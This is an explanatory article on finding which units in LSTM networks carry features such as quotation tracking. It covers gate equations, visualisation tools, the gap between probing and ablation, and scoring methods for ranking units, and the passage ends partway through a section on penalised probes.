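# Finding the units that carry features in LSTM networks

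## What an LSTM stores and what it means for a unit to carry a feature

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a neural network that processes sequences such as text, speech or daily rainfall. It takes in one item at a time and after each one updates a fixed-size set of numbers that serves as its memory. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the design in 1997, and by the mid-2010s researchers had used it to advance handwriting recognition, machine translation and speech modelling.

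Training adjusts the network's weights to improve its predictions, without anyone specifying what each number in the memory should represent. Even so, a single number sometimes tracks something a person can name, such as whether the text is currently inside quotation marks.

Transformers have largely replaced LSTMs in language modelling, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes them as the dominant architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Recurrent language models still appear. *xLSTM 7B* (Beck, Pöppel and colleagues, 2025) presents one with seven billion parameters, whose memory is a matrix instead of the LSTM's vector. But the classic LSTM is now used mostly outside language modelling. *AIFL* (Taccari, Tazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a global river-flow model for the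 European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, built around a single-layer LSTM and trained on 18,588 river basins. LSTMs also suit sensors and other small devices. *COBALT* (2026), a paper on LSTM hardware, notes that the memory an LSTM needs per step stays the same however long the sequence gets, while a transformer's attention needs more resources as the sequence grows. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) still recommends the LSTM as a strong baseline for specialised time series with limited data. According to *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), streaming speech recognition also relies heavily on a recurrent design, the RNN transducer, though its recurrent part need not be an LSTM.

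Transformers are catching up in some of these areas too. Ozer, Papp and colleagues (2026) note in *RiverFormer* that operational river forecasting still relies mainly on recurrent models, but they report that a transformer beat an LSTM trained on the same data with the same computing budget. The transformer's median skill score across gauges was 0.59, compared with 0.54 for the LSTM, where 1 is perfect.

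LSTMs are worth analysing partly because people still depend on them and partly because they are convenient to study. An LSTM carries everything it retains about the past in two vectors, which an analyst can record in full, whereas a transformer keeps a separate record of each earlier position and can access any of them. Barez and colleagues list how recurrent models store and update information among the field's open problems, since most current methods were developed for transformers.

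### Why a sequence model needs a running memory

When a network predicts the next character of a text, the chance of a closing quotation mark depends on whether a quotation is open, and the opening mark may be hundreds of characters back. A model that takes in only a fixed window of recent characters has no access to the opening mark once it falls outside the window. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) compared such a model with an LSTM on the source code of the Linux kernel. The model restricted to the previous 20 characters had a test loss of 0.889, and the LSTM had a loss of 0.84, where lower is better. The LSTM also did better on the special characters that require long-range information. The 20-character model took up 3 gigabytes, while their largest recurrent network took up 11 megabytes.

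A recurrent network gets round the window by carrying a vector forward from step to step. In the plainest version the update is

```
h_t = tanh(W_x x_t + W_h h_(t−1))
```

Here x_t is the input at step t and h_t is the hidden state, the vector the network passes to the next step and to the output. The weight matrices W_x and W_h stay the same at every step, and tanh maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. In principle h_t can depend on every input so far.

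In practice such networks are hard to train over long spans. Training sends an error signal backwards through the steps, and each step multiplies it by some factor. Over 100 steps, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the signal to about 0.003 per cent of its original size, while a factor of 1.1 increases it nearly 14,000-fold.

### The LSTM equations

The LSTM adds a second vector, the cell state c, and changes it mainly by addition. A unit is one numbered dimension of an LSTM layer, with its own cell value, its own hidden value and three gates. Papers also call it a neuron, a cell or a dimension. For one unit, one step of the computation is:

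```
f   = σ(w_f · x_t + r_f · h_(t−1) + b_f)       forget gate
i   = σ(w_i · x_t + r_i · h_(t−1) + b_i)       input gate
o   = σ(w_o · x_t + r_o · h_(t−1) + b_o)       output gate
g   = tanh(w_g · x_t + r_g · h_(t−1) + b_g)    candidate value
c_t = f × c_(t−1) + i × g                      cell value
h_t = o × tanh(c_t)                            hidden value
```

In the first four lines, x_t and h_(t−1) are whole vectors, each w and r is a list of weights, and each b is a single number, the bias. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so each gate sets the fraction of a signal that gets through. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell value the unit keeps, and despite its name, a value of 1 keeps everything. The candidate value is new content that could be added to the cell, and the input gate sets how much of it is added. The output gate sets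 how much of the cell value the unit passes to the rest of the network.

Only the forget gate shrinks the error signal as it passes backward along the cell state. If the gate stays at 0.99, 37 per cent of the signal remains after 100 steps.

In these equations, a unit's cell value depends directly on its own previous cell value and on no other unit's. But the gates take the whole layer's hidden values as input, so the rest of the layer can control what a unit keeps and writes. The output gate controls how much of c reaches h, so a unit can hold a value in its cell for a long time while its hidden value stays near zero, and an analyst who records only h would miss that value.

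The original LSTM had no forget gate, which is equivalent to setting f to 1 at every step. Researchers proposed the gate in 2000, according to *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015). In *LSTM* (2015), Greff, Srivastava and colleagues trained the standard network and eight variants, each with a single change, on speech, handwriting and music, in a total of 5,400 runs. No variant improved significantly on the standard design, and the forget gate and the tanh in the last line of the equations above were the most critical parts. Their standard version also has "peephole" connections, which let the gates read the cell state directly. Karpathy and colleagues leave these out, as do the equations above.

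### A unit that follows quotation marks

Karpathy and colleagues remark that writing down weights for a unit that tracks quotations is a simple exercise. One solution, for text with distinct opening and closing marks, sets all recurrent weights to zero. Let "open" equal 1 when the current character is an opening mark and 0 otherwise, and define "close" the same way for the closing mark.

```
f = σ(5 − 10 × close)
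i = σ(−5 + 10 × open)
g = tanh(3 × open)
o = σ(5)
```

With these weights, the forget gate stays at 0.993 except at a closing mark, where it drops to 0.007. The input gate stays near zero except at an opening mark, where it rises to 0.993. The output gate is always 0.993. On a short quotation, the unit runs as follows:

| Character | f | i | g | Cell value c | Hidden value h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
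| space | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| “ | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.752 |
| G | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.982 | 0.749 |
| o | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.975 | 0.746 |
| . | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.969 | 0.743 |
| ” | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| space | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

At the opening mark, the new cell value is 0.993 × 0 + 0.993 × 0.995 = 0.988. Each ordinary character multiplies it by 0.993 and adds nothing. The closing mark multiplies it by 0.007, which nearly erases it.

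A unit needs a forget gate very close to 1 to hold a value for long, because the small loss at each character compounds. A real quotation unit in one of Karpathy's networks held its value for about 230 characters. Over that length, the invented unit's value would fall to 0.21. Raising the forget gate's bias from 5 to 8, and changing the closing weight from −10 to −13 so that erasing still works, would leave it at 0.91.

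Straight quotation marks are harder, because the same character has to switch the unit on and off. The unit then needs its own previous state as an input, which the recurrent weights can supply. Let "quote" equal 1 at any quotation mark, and set

```
f = σ(5 − 10 × quote)
i = σ(−5 + 10 × quote)
g = tanh(3 × quote − 4 × h_(t−1))
```

with the output gate as before. If h was 0, a mark writes 0.99. If h was about 0.75, the two terms in the candidate cancel and the mark writes roughly nothing. On the same short quotation the cell value goes to 0.99, drifts to 0.95 and drops to 0.07 at the closing mark, which looks much like the table. But this version leaks faster. After 50 ordinary characters it has drifted to 0.43, the terms no longer cancel, and the closing mark sets it to 0.88. The unit is then on outside the quotation.

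### Three claims about a unit

A feature is a property of the input that someone can label or measure, such as being inside quotation marks, plural number, or snow depth. Barez and colleagues instead call the property a "concept" and use "feature" for the structure inside the network that corresponds to it.

When a paper reports that a unit "represents" quotations, it may mean that the feature can be read from the unit's value, that the network uses that value to make its predictions, or that the analyst knows how the network computes that value. Each of these can be true without the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

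Labelled recordings are enough to support the claim that a feature can be read from a unit. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier or regression that an analyst trains to predict the feature from recorded states. For a single unit, the probe can be a simple cut-off, such as "inside a quotation if h is above 0.4". The analyst should test the probe on text that was not used to choose the unit or the cut-off. A large probe can succeed by memorising, so Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on random labels and checking that it does much worse on them.

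Even a perfect probe leaves some ambiguity about which feature it has detected. The cell value in the table falls by a fixed proportion with each character, so a sufficiently precise probe could also recover the number of characters since the opening mark. The unit therefore carries that count as a second feature, but this does not show whether anything in the network responds to it.

To see why, suppose the invented unit is in a network whose output layer multiplies the unit's hidden value by 4 and adds the result to the score for a closing mark. Inside a quotation, this adds about 3 to the score, which multiplies the odds of a closing mark against any other character by about 20. The slow decay hardly changes this. In a second network, the output weight is 0 and no other unit reads the value. The unit's recordings are identical in both networks, and any probe scores the same on them, but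 in the second network the unit has no effect on the output.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists. An internal state can carry task-relevant information in a format that later stages could read and still play no causal part. They say explicitly that decoding a feature cannot show that the system uses it.

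The gap also appears in trained networks. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, studied the multilingual version of BERT, a transformer with 768 neurons in each layer's word representation. They used three methods to rank the neurons for grammatical attributes such as number and tense, then changed the values of the top-ranked neurons and measured the effect on the model's predictions. Two of the rankings came from probes. The third compared neurons' average values between labels. It did not excel when judged by a probe's accuracy, but the neurons it selected had more effect on the model. The information the neurons encoded overlapped with the information the model used, but the two were not the same. BERT is not an LSTM, but the argument does not depend on the architecture.

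Evidence of use therefore has to come from interfering with the network. Ablation removes a unit's contribution, usually by setting its value to zero, and measures what changes. Zeroing the hidden value inside a quotation cuts the odds of a closing mark by a factor of about 20 in the first network above, but changes nothing in the second. Clamping holds a unit at a chosen value while the network runs. For example, fixing the hidden value at 0.75 in text with no quotation should make the first network produce stray closing marks.

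Both tests can mislead. In the invented unit, zero means "outside a quotation", so setting the unit to zero inside a quotation gives the rest of the network false information. In a unit that rests at −0.75 when off and 0.75 when on, zero would be a value the unit rarely takes. An ablation that changes little also does not prove that the unit has no effect. If a second unit carries the same feature with the same output weight, the two together multiply the odds by about 400, and removing one still leaves a factor of 20, which may be enough for the right prediction. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that redundant pathways can preserve a behaviour after the part that normally produces it is removed.

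Explaining how a unit gets its value also requires evidence about the gates at each step, the weights behind them, the contributions of particular past inputs, and what happens when someone changes those inputs. Attribution divides a value into the shares that separate inputs contributed. Because the cell update is additive, the cell value can be written as a sum over past inputs. The two invented units show why recordings of c alone are not enough. One responds to the identity of the mark and the other to the mark together with its own earlier state, yet their traces are nearly indistinguishable on short quotations and can be told apart only on a long one.

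Jacqueline Harding's criteria for representation, as summarised in *Representation in large language models* (2025), require that a pattern of activity carry information about a property, that the system use this information, and that the pattern be capable of misrepresenting the property. The straight-mark unit's value of 0.88 after a long quotation has closed would be a misrepresentation if the network reads the unit, and it would explain a wrongly predicted closing mark. *Representation in large language models* rejects the third requirement because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success in a task. For unit analysis, this disagreement seems to matter less than the practical check it suggests, which is whether the network's errors follow the unit's errors.

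### One unit or many

Everything so far assumes that one unit is dedicated to the feature. A feature can be stored in one or a few units, which is called a local code, or spread over many, which is called a distributed code.

The equations give some reason to expect local codes. Barez and colleagues explain that single neurons are meaningful to study when the network applies an operation to each one separately, because this distinguishes the individual axes of the space. The same reasoning should apply to an LSTM's cell state, where each unit has its own gates. But the gates and the output layer read the hidden state through full weight matrices, which can combine units in any proportion, so a feature doesn't have to be carried by a single unit.

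An analyst who examines units one at a time can miss a feature that two units carry together. Let q be 1 inside a quotation and 0 outside, and let s be 1 or −1 according to some unrelated property of the text. Suppose one unit has the hidden value 0.2q + 0.6s and another has 0.2q − 0.6s. If all four combinations of q and s are equally common, the best single cut-off on either unit gets q right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for always guessing the same answer. The sum of the two values is 0.4q, which gives the right answer every time, and an output layer can compute that sum with two equal weights.

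## Recording the states and looking at them

To find a unit that carries a feature, the analyst first runs the trained network over text with its weights fixed and saves the internal values after each input item. This gives a table with one row per item and one column per unit, alongside the input and any available labels, such as "inside a quotation".

### What to save

Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) built *LSTMVis*, an interactive viewer that accepts cell values, hidden values or gates. They found cell states easier to work with but don't give a reason. One may be that the output gate can hide what a cell holds. For example, if a unit that tracks quotations had an output gate that opened only at punctuation, its hidden value would jump up and down throughout a quotation while its cell value stayed steady.

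Hidden values (h) are better than cell values (c) for studying what the rest of the network receives, because the gates and the output layer take h, not c, as input. Differences in c can also look more important than they are. When c rises from 2 to 4, tanh(c) rises only from 0.964 to 0.999. Plotting tanh(c) is a reasonable compromise, since it gives the hidden value the unit would have with its output gate fully open.

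Gate values help to explain why a unit changed. Suppose a cell value falls from 1 to 0.24 over a line of 70 characters. A forget gate of 0.98, which shrinks the value by 2% at every character, would cause this, and so would a forget gate of 1 with a write of −0.0108 at every character. Halfway along the line, the value would be 0.49 in the first case and 0.62 in the second, a difference that is easy to miss in a noisy trace but immediately clear from the gate recordings.

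PyTorch's built-in LSTM layer returns the top layer's hidden values at every step, but it returns cell values only for the last step and doesn't return the gates. The usual solution is to feed in one item at a time and copy the state after each. *Visualising state space representations of LSTM networks* (Smith, Smith and colleagues, 2018) does this with small networks that predict waves. The analyst can then recompute the gates from the inputs, the saved hidden values and the weights, which takes less storage than saving the gates. For two layers of 650 units and a million words, the cell values alone take 5.2 gigabytes at four bytes each. Saving the hidden values, the three gates and the candidate value as well brings the total to about 31 gigabytes.

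Recording every layer is worthwhile if there is enough storage, because a feature may be easier to read from a lower layer, before the layers above have mixed it with others. The output layer usually takes input only from the top layer, so a unit in a lower layer can affect a prediction only through the layers above it.

Recording only the last step may be enough for a classifier that assigns one label to a whole review, although using averaged states instead can change which units stand out. For a feature that switches on and off within a sequence, the analyst needs the state at every step. The hypothetical quotation unit from the previous section would be near zero at the end of almost every paragraph, so it would look inactive if only last steps were recorded.

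Timing also causes mistakes. The state at step t already includes item t, so a quotation unit switches on in the row for the opening mark, while a language model's prediction from that row is for the next character. Labels that are off by one row can make a good unit look mediocre. The first rows of a recording are also unusual, because the network starts from a state of zeros. Smith and colleagues give their networks one full period of the wave to build up a meaningful state. In a bidirectional LSTM, which combines a forward-reading network with a backward-reading one, a unit in the backward half can switch on before a human reader has any reason to expect it.

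### Colouring text by a single unit

The simplest display prints the text and colours each character by one unit's value. Karpathy and colleagues did this with character-level LSTMs trained on *War and Peace* (3.3 million characters) and the source code of the Linux kernel (6.2 million). They coloured each character by tanh(c), from red at −1 to blue at 1.

One cell behaved as a line-length counter, starting high after each line break and falling slowly with every character until the next. Other cells switched on inside quotations, inside strings or comments in the code, or inside the parentheses after an "if". Another rose as the code became more deeply indented. People already knew that an LSTM could in principle do such things, but it was less clear that ordinary training on real text would produce such cells. As far as Karpathy and colleagues knew, nobody had demonstrated it.

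The quotation cell held its value for about 230 characters, even though training unrolled the network for only 100 steps. No error signal could directly connect a closing mark to an opening mark more than 100 characters earlier. Karpathy and colleagues hypothesise that such cells first develop on shorter patterns and then generalise to longer ones. The invented quotation unit shows how this could happen. Its weights do not encode distance, so a solution that works over 80 characters also works over 230 if the forget gate is close enough to 1.

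The line-length cell is also consistent with the LSTM's ability to predict line breaks. These come about every 70 characters in the *War and Peace* file, and the LSTM predicted them clearly better than the model restricted to 20 characters, so something in the network must track the distance from the last break. But the comparison is between whole models, so it doesn't establish that the predictions depend on this cell.

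The coloured passages also don't show how common such cells are, because the paper presents a handful of examples without a count. Karpathy has informally estimated that about 5 per cent of cells have an interpretable pattern.

### How often the gates are open or shut

Karpathy and colleagues also summarised the gates of every unit, including those that nobody could interpret. They called a gate left-saturated when its value was below 0.1 and right-saturated when it was above 0.9. They then computed the fraction of time each gate was left-saturated and right-saturated on test text.

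Many forget gates were often right-saturated, and some almost always were. Karpathy and colleagues describe the units with those gates as nearly perfect integrators, meaning they keep adding new content to what they already hold. No forget gate was consistently left-saturated, so no unit discarded its previous contents at every step. The output gates were neither always open nor always shut, which is a practical reason not to treat h as a copy of c.

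In the second and third layers of a three-layer network, gates were often close to fully open or fully shut, while in the first layer they mostly took intermediate values. Karpathy and colleagues found this in all the models and say they struggle to explain it. An analyst looking for units that behave like switches might therefore start above the first layer, although a unit with intermediate gate values may still be readable.

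Saturation is a coarse guide to how long a unit remembers, because a threshold of 0.9 covers very different units. If a forget gate stays at one value and the unit writes nothing new, the time until half of the cell value is left is:

| Forget gate | Steps until half is left |
| --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 7 |
| 0.97 | 23 |
| 0.99 | 69 |
| 0.997 | 231 |
| 0.999 | 693 |

All but the first row count as right-saturated.

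The statistic also hides rare resets. Suppose a text has one closing quotation mark every 200 characters. The invented unit's forget gate is then above 0.9 for 99.5 per cent of the time, so on a saturation plot the unit would be almost next to one that never erases anything. Yet resetting at closing marks is what makes it a quotation unit. It would help to list the characters at which a mostly open forget gate closes, which for this unit would all be closing marks.

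### Searching for passages that switch on the same units

Colouring shows one unit at a time, and the analyst has to guess which units to examine. With Strobelt and colleagues' LSTMVis, the analyst instead first picks a passage that might show a feature. LSTMVis finds the units that are active there, then searches the rest of the data for passages where the same units are active.

Their display draws each unit as a line that runs across the words. An early version used a heatmap, with one row per unit and colour showing its value. They dropped the heatmap because it didn't scale to large layers, made values hard to read, and drew attention to neighbouring rows even though the order of units has no meaning.

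To select units, the analyst sets a threshold and marks a range of words. A unit is "on" if its value is at or above the threshold at every word in the range. The analyst can also require the unit to be off just before the range, just after it, or both.

For example, an invented network with five units processes the sentence "They sold the old barn yesterday." The analyst marks "the old barn" and sets the threshold at 0.5.

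| Unit | sold | the | old | barn | yesterday |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Units 1, 2 and 5 are on throughout the phrase. If the analyst requires units to be off at "sold", unit 2 drops out. If they must also be off at "yesterday", unit 5 drops out and only unit 1 is left. With a threshold of 0.3 instead, unit 3 also passes all these conditions.

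Unit 4 follows the phrase as closely as unit 1 does, but with the opposite sign, so the rule never selects it. The sign of a unit is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of the weights for its candidate value and of every weight applied to its hidden value leaves the network's outputs unchanged. An analyst using this rule should therefore run it again with all the values negated.

To find matches, LSTMVis takes other ranges of words and collects the units that are on throughout each one. It ranks the ranges by how many of these units are also in the selection. Ties go to the range with fewer additional units, and the length of the range serves as a further tie-break. With the selection of units 1, 2 and 5, four invented passages would rank as follows:

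| Passage | Units on | Shared with the selection | In either set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a new car | 1, 2, 5 | 3 | 3 |
| my two sisters | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 3 | 4 |
| has been | 2, 5 | 2 | 3 |
| quickly | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Unit 2 is on in all four passages and adds one to every score, so it doesn't help to distinguish them. The conditions at the edges help to remove such units. When the analyst uses these conditions, LSTMVis also applies them to the candidate passages.

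The viewer shows the 50 best matches, with optional labels such as parts of speech beside them. It will nearly always find 50, because many ranges can match by chance. If three selected units were each on half the time, independently of one another and of the text, a million candidate ranges would include about 125,000 perfect matches. A list full of noun phrases is therefore evidence that the units track noun phrases only if noun phrases are less common among candidate ranges in general.

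#### What the viewer turned up

Strobelt and colleagues first tried an artificial language of parentheses and digits, in which parentheses nest up to four levels deep and each digit gives the current level. In an LSTM with two layers of 300 units, the cell states changed mostly at parentheses. Selecting an opening parenthesis and the digit 4 picked out several units that were also on elsewhere on the fourth level. One of those places was an empty pair of parentheses, which suggests that the units were not simply copying the last digit. Artificial languages like this allow much stricter tests of counting, because the correct count is known at every step.

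For English, they trained a language model with two layers of 650 units on the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text with grammatical labels. They selected the phrase "a very marked improvement" and required the units to switch off when the network read "improvement". The matches were all noun phrases, beginning with different words. When they started a selection at "has invited", the matches were verb phrases.

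They note that the viewer can't confirm a hypothesis of this type, so they checked it separately. They computed the set of active units for every multi-word phrase in a labelled part of the corpus and projected the sets onto two dimensions, where noun phrases and verb phrases separated. This is better evidence than the two searches because it covers all the phrases, not just those someone selected. But it doesn't show what the units respond to. Noun phrases and verb phrases contain different parts of speech, so units that react to nouns or adjectives one word at a time could produce much of the same separation.

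The clearest single units were in a network that learned to predict the next chord in a collection of rock and pop songs containing 219,000 chords. Some units switched on at the start of a standard progression and stayed on until it resolved, even when the number of chords in between varied.

In text and biological data, Strobelt and colleagues rarely found single units with a clear meaning, apart from units for quotation marks, brackets and commas. This fits Karpathy's examples, most of which also follow punctuation or layout. Punctuation and layout have definite start and end points, which a unit with its own forget gate handles easily. Grammatical phrases are less regular, and the evidence for noun phrases came from a set of units.

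Other people have used the viewer on quite different sequences. *Predicting Process Behaviour using Deep Learning* (2016) applies it to logs of business processes and identifies units for particular events, and one for a three-event sequence in which an application is accepted and finalised. A genomics researcher used the viewer mainly for debugging and noticed that one layer of his network was using very few of its units.

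### Views of the whole vector

Line plots become harder to read as layers gain units. Strobelt and colleagues say they are hard to read above about 500 units, and Smith and colleagues had trouble with just 64. An alternative is to treat the whole state as one point and follow its movement.

Smith and colleagues use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which recorded states vary most. They keep two directions, so each time step becomes a point on a two-dimensional plot. Their first task was to predict a square wave that repeats every 16 samples. After an initial period, the cell state of the 64-unit network followed a loop, returning to nearly the same point at the same position in each wave. It stayed close to this loop when they replaced the true input with the network's own predictions. They conclude that the network had an internal model of the wave and used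 the input mainly to stay synchronized with it.

On a signal that alternated between two square waves and two triangle waves, the path had distinct parts for each shape. It also differed slightly between the first and second square waves, which makes sense because the network must distinguish them to predict what comes next.

The results were less clear on real data. Smith and colleagues trained a network to predict hourly water use in student housing, and most individual cell values had little visible relation to the signal. The projected states did correlate with the predicted values, and their path left its normal course two hours before one unusual prediction. But some correlation is expected whatever the network has learned, because its output is a function of its state. When the network ran on its own predictions, the state settled in the middle of the plot. Smith and colleagues think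 the network may have relied more on current input than on stored information.

Colouring the points by a label from outside the network avoids that circularity. *PCA visualization of LSTM hidden layer activity of an example 7-hidden-unit network* does this for a memory task in which the network compares each stimulus with the one two places back. It has a separate plot for each of nine steps. Each dot is one trial, and its colour shows which of six stimuli the network received at the start. An analyst can see whether the six groups stay separate during the delay.

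PCA can also hide a feature. The previous section ended with two units whose values were 0.2q + 0.6s and 0.2q − 0.6s, where q marks quotations and s is an unrelated property. In PCA on these two units, a direction that follows s has 97 per cent of the variance and one that follows q has 3 per cent. Both directions appear on the plot because there are only two units, but in a network with hundreds of units, the plot would probably leave out a direction with so little variance, even if it determined every closing quotation mark.

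Before they built their search tool, Strobelt and colleagues found that projections and summary statistics revealed few interpretable patterns on large datasets. This is compatible with the repeating-wave example, because a network processing a repeating wave has essentially one thing to track, which dominates the plot, while a language model tracks many things at once.

Clustering keeps more of the detail. An analyst can group steps with nearby state vectors and read the text at those steps. In co-clustering, the analyst measures how much each unit changes on average when the network reads each word, then groups units with similar responses and words with similar effects at the same time. Averages can reveal weak signals, such as the 0.2 average increase in both units inside quotations in the two-unit example. *Visualizing RNN States with Predictive Semantic Encodings* (2019) mentions an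 earlier viewer based on co-clustering, but instead displays each state by the outputs it would predict, which lets an analyst compare different types of internal state in the same terms.

#### A clinical tool with a different idea of hidden states

Some displays labelled "hidden states" contain no unit values. *L-VISP* (Floricel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that predicts the symptoms of head and neck cancer patients a year after treatment, using data from 937 patients. A bidirectional LSTM makes the predictions. To explain them, the system uses a second LSTM of a different design, whose attention mechanism assigns weights to earlier time points and to other symptoms. The system averages these weights over patients and shows them as a grid.

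Floricel and colleagues describe this as looking inside the first network and exposing its memory. But the weights belong to the second network, which learned from the patients' histories, not from the first network's states. The two networks could make similar predictions for different reasons, so the grid is weak evidence about how the first network works. Researchers can still use it to form hypotheses about the data, such as an unexpected link between tooth problems and later difficulty swallowing, which the team's oncologist wanted to investigate further.

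Recording the hidden states directly would have been feasible, because the predicting network has a single recurrent layer of size ten, which gives only about 20 hidden values per time point even with both directions. Floricel and colleagues evaluated the tool with two data modellers, their own visualisation team and the oncologist, all co-authors. The modellers found it useful for comparing groups of patients, but that does not show that the explanations are correct.

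### Why hand-picked examples mislead

Choosing units by eye can produce false matches, because there are many units and people are good at seeing patterns. Suppose a feature is on for some words of a ten-word passage and off for the others. A unit that switched on and off at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the whole pattern, so in a network with 1,300 such units, about one would match by luck. Real units change more slowly than random ones, which makes accidental matches more likely for features that last several words. A unit found on one passage therefore has to be tested on others.

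More data doesn't help if the analyst only looks at the highest values. Suppose a text has a million characters, 10 per cent of them inside quotations, and a unit is on for 90 per cent of the characters inside quotations and 20 per cent of those outside. It is then on for 90,000 characters inside and 180,000 outside, so two-thirds of the places where it is on are outside quotations. If its values are slightly higher inside, the top 50 examples could still all come from quotations. In a random sample of 50 places where the unit is on, about 17 would come from quotations.

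The choice of text can mislead in the same way. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron in the transformer BERT whose top sentences in one dataset strongly suggested song titles. Among 58,645 sentences from a Wikipedia question-answering dataset, the same neuron's top sentences had nothing to do with song titles. Many other neurons behaved similarly. The paper recommends using several datasets. In an LSTM, a quotation unit found using a novel could be tested on news reports, or a comment unit found using the Linux kernel could be tested on code by other programmers.

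Random samples should cover the whole range of a unit's values. An analyst might take 20 places where the unit is high, 20 where it is intermediate, 20 where it is low and 20 from anywhere, and label them without seeing the values. Adding random examples to the top ones does not always make a unit's numerical score reliable. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) found that a correlation score computed on such a mixture failed one of the paper's basic checks.

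Counter-examples can be more informative than further matches. For a proposed quotation unit, the analyst should look for quotations where it is off and places outside quotations where it is on. Writing new test text also helps. If the unit stays off when the analyst deletes the opening mark but leaves the speech, it probably follows the mark rather than the style of spoken dialogue. An apostrophe, a nested quotation, or a 500-character quotation can each expose a different shortcut. For the line-length cell, a 200-character line would show whether its value keeps falling past the usual 70 characters.

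A report on readable units should include how many units the analyst examined and how many had an explanation that held up on new text. Without these counts, a reader who sees four striking pictures can't tell whether the network has four readable units or four hundred. A random sample of units gives a rough estimate of the proportion that are readable. If 3 out of 60 sampled units are readable, the estimate is 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 14 per cent.

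## Ranking units by how well they track a feature

An analyst who has recorded a network's states and labelled the text can score every unit by how well it tracks the label, then sort the units by score. This covers all 1,300 units of a network as easily as one, and it doesn't depend on which traces look striking. But some units near the top score well by chance, and different scoring methods put different units at the top.

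### Scores for one unit and one label

Suppose a unit has these hidden values at ten characters:

| Label | Hidden values |
| --- | --- |
| Inside a quotation | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 |
| Outside | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0, 0 |

If the label is 1 inside and 0 outside, its correlation with the unit is 0.84. Correlation ranges from −1 to 1, but a unit's sign is arbitrary, so the analyst should rank units by the absolute value of their correlation.

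The area under the curve (AUC) is the fraction of pairs of one inside and one outside value in which the inside value is higher. Here that is 23 of 24 pairs, so the AUC is 0.96. An unrelated unit scores about 0.5, and a unit that separates the labels perfectly with the opposite sign scores 0. Only the order of the values matters, so c and tanh(c) always have the same AUC.

Explained variance is the share of a unit's variance that disappears once the analyst knows the label. Here the overall variance is 0.086 and the average variance within the two groups is 0.026, so the label explains 70 per cent. For a yes-or-no label this is the correlation squared, but explained variance also works for labels with many unordered values, such as which word the network has just read. Such labels get inflated scores, because a label with K values explains about (K − 1)/(n − 1) of even an unrelated unit's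 variance over n independent steps. For 5,000 different words in a text of 50,000 words, that is 10 per cent.

The F1 score requires a yes-or-no decision at each step. One way to make that decision is with a Gaussian mixture model, here by fitting a bell curve to the values under each label and assigning each step to the more probable label. In the example, this puts the cut-off at about 0.35, so the unit misses one quotation character (0.3) and wrongly includes one character outside the quotation (0.4). Precision, the share of detections that are correct, and recall, the share of quotation characters detected, are both 3/4, so F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.75.

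F1 and AUC can differ sharply for rare features. If a feature is present at 100 of 10,000 steps, and a unit is on at 90 of those and at 5 per cent of the rest, the unit's AUC is 0.93, but its F1 is only 0.26 because 495 of its 585 detections are wrong. For a rare feature, F1 is closer to what an analyst would notice when reading the text.

Antverg and Belinkov introduced an even simpler ranking, which scores each unit by the absolute difference between its average values under the two labels (0.5 here). It is very fast, but it doesn't divide by the unit's spread, so a unit with a wide range can outrank one with a narrower range that separates the labels better.

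All of these methods score units one at a time. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021), a survey, lists this as their main limitation, because they can't select units that work as a group. The two units from the first section that carry a quotation feature only in their sum would both score poorly for it.

### Probes with penalties

A probe that takes all the units at once can find such pairs. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, trained probes of this type on LSTM translation systems and language models. The encoder of each translation system, the part that reads the source sentence, had 2,000 units. They recorded the units at each word and trained a logistic regression to predict the word's label, such as noun or verb:

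```
P(label l | z) = exp(θ_l · z) / Σ_k exp(θ_k · z)

loss = −Σ log P(correct label) + λ1 × Σ|θ| + λ2 × Σθ²
```

Here z is the vector of unit values, and θ_l has one weight per unit for label l. The first term of the loss falls as the probe gives the correct labels higher probability. The other two terms, the L1 penalty (λ1) and the L2 penalty (λ2), penalise large weights, and their combination is called an elastic net.

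The L1 and L2 penalties treat correlated units differently. Suppose two units are identical and the probe needs a total weight of 4 on them. The L1 penalty is 4 whether the weights are 4 and 0 or 2 and 2. The L2 penalty is 16 for the first choice and 8 for the second, so the probe splits the weight evenly. More generally, L2 gives each of k identical predictors 1/k of the weight that one would get alone, as *Evaluation of the lasso and the elastic net in genome-wide association studies* explains. Real units are rarely identical, and L1 tends to put all the weight on a slightly better one. *Simulation Studies as Designed Experiments* lists L1 regression's tendency to select a single variable from a highly correlated group as a known limitation.

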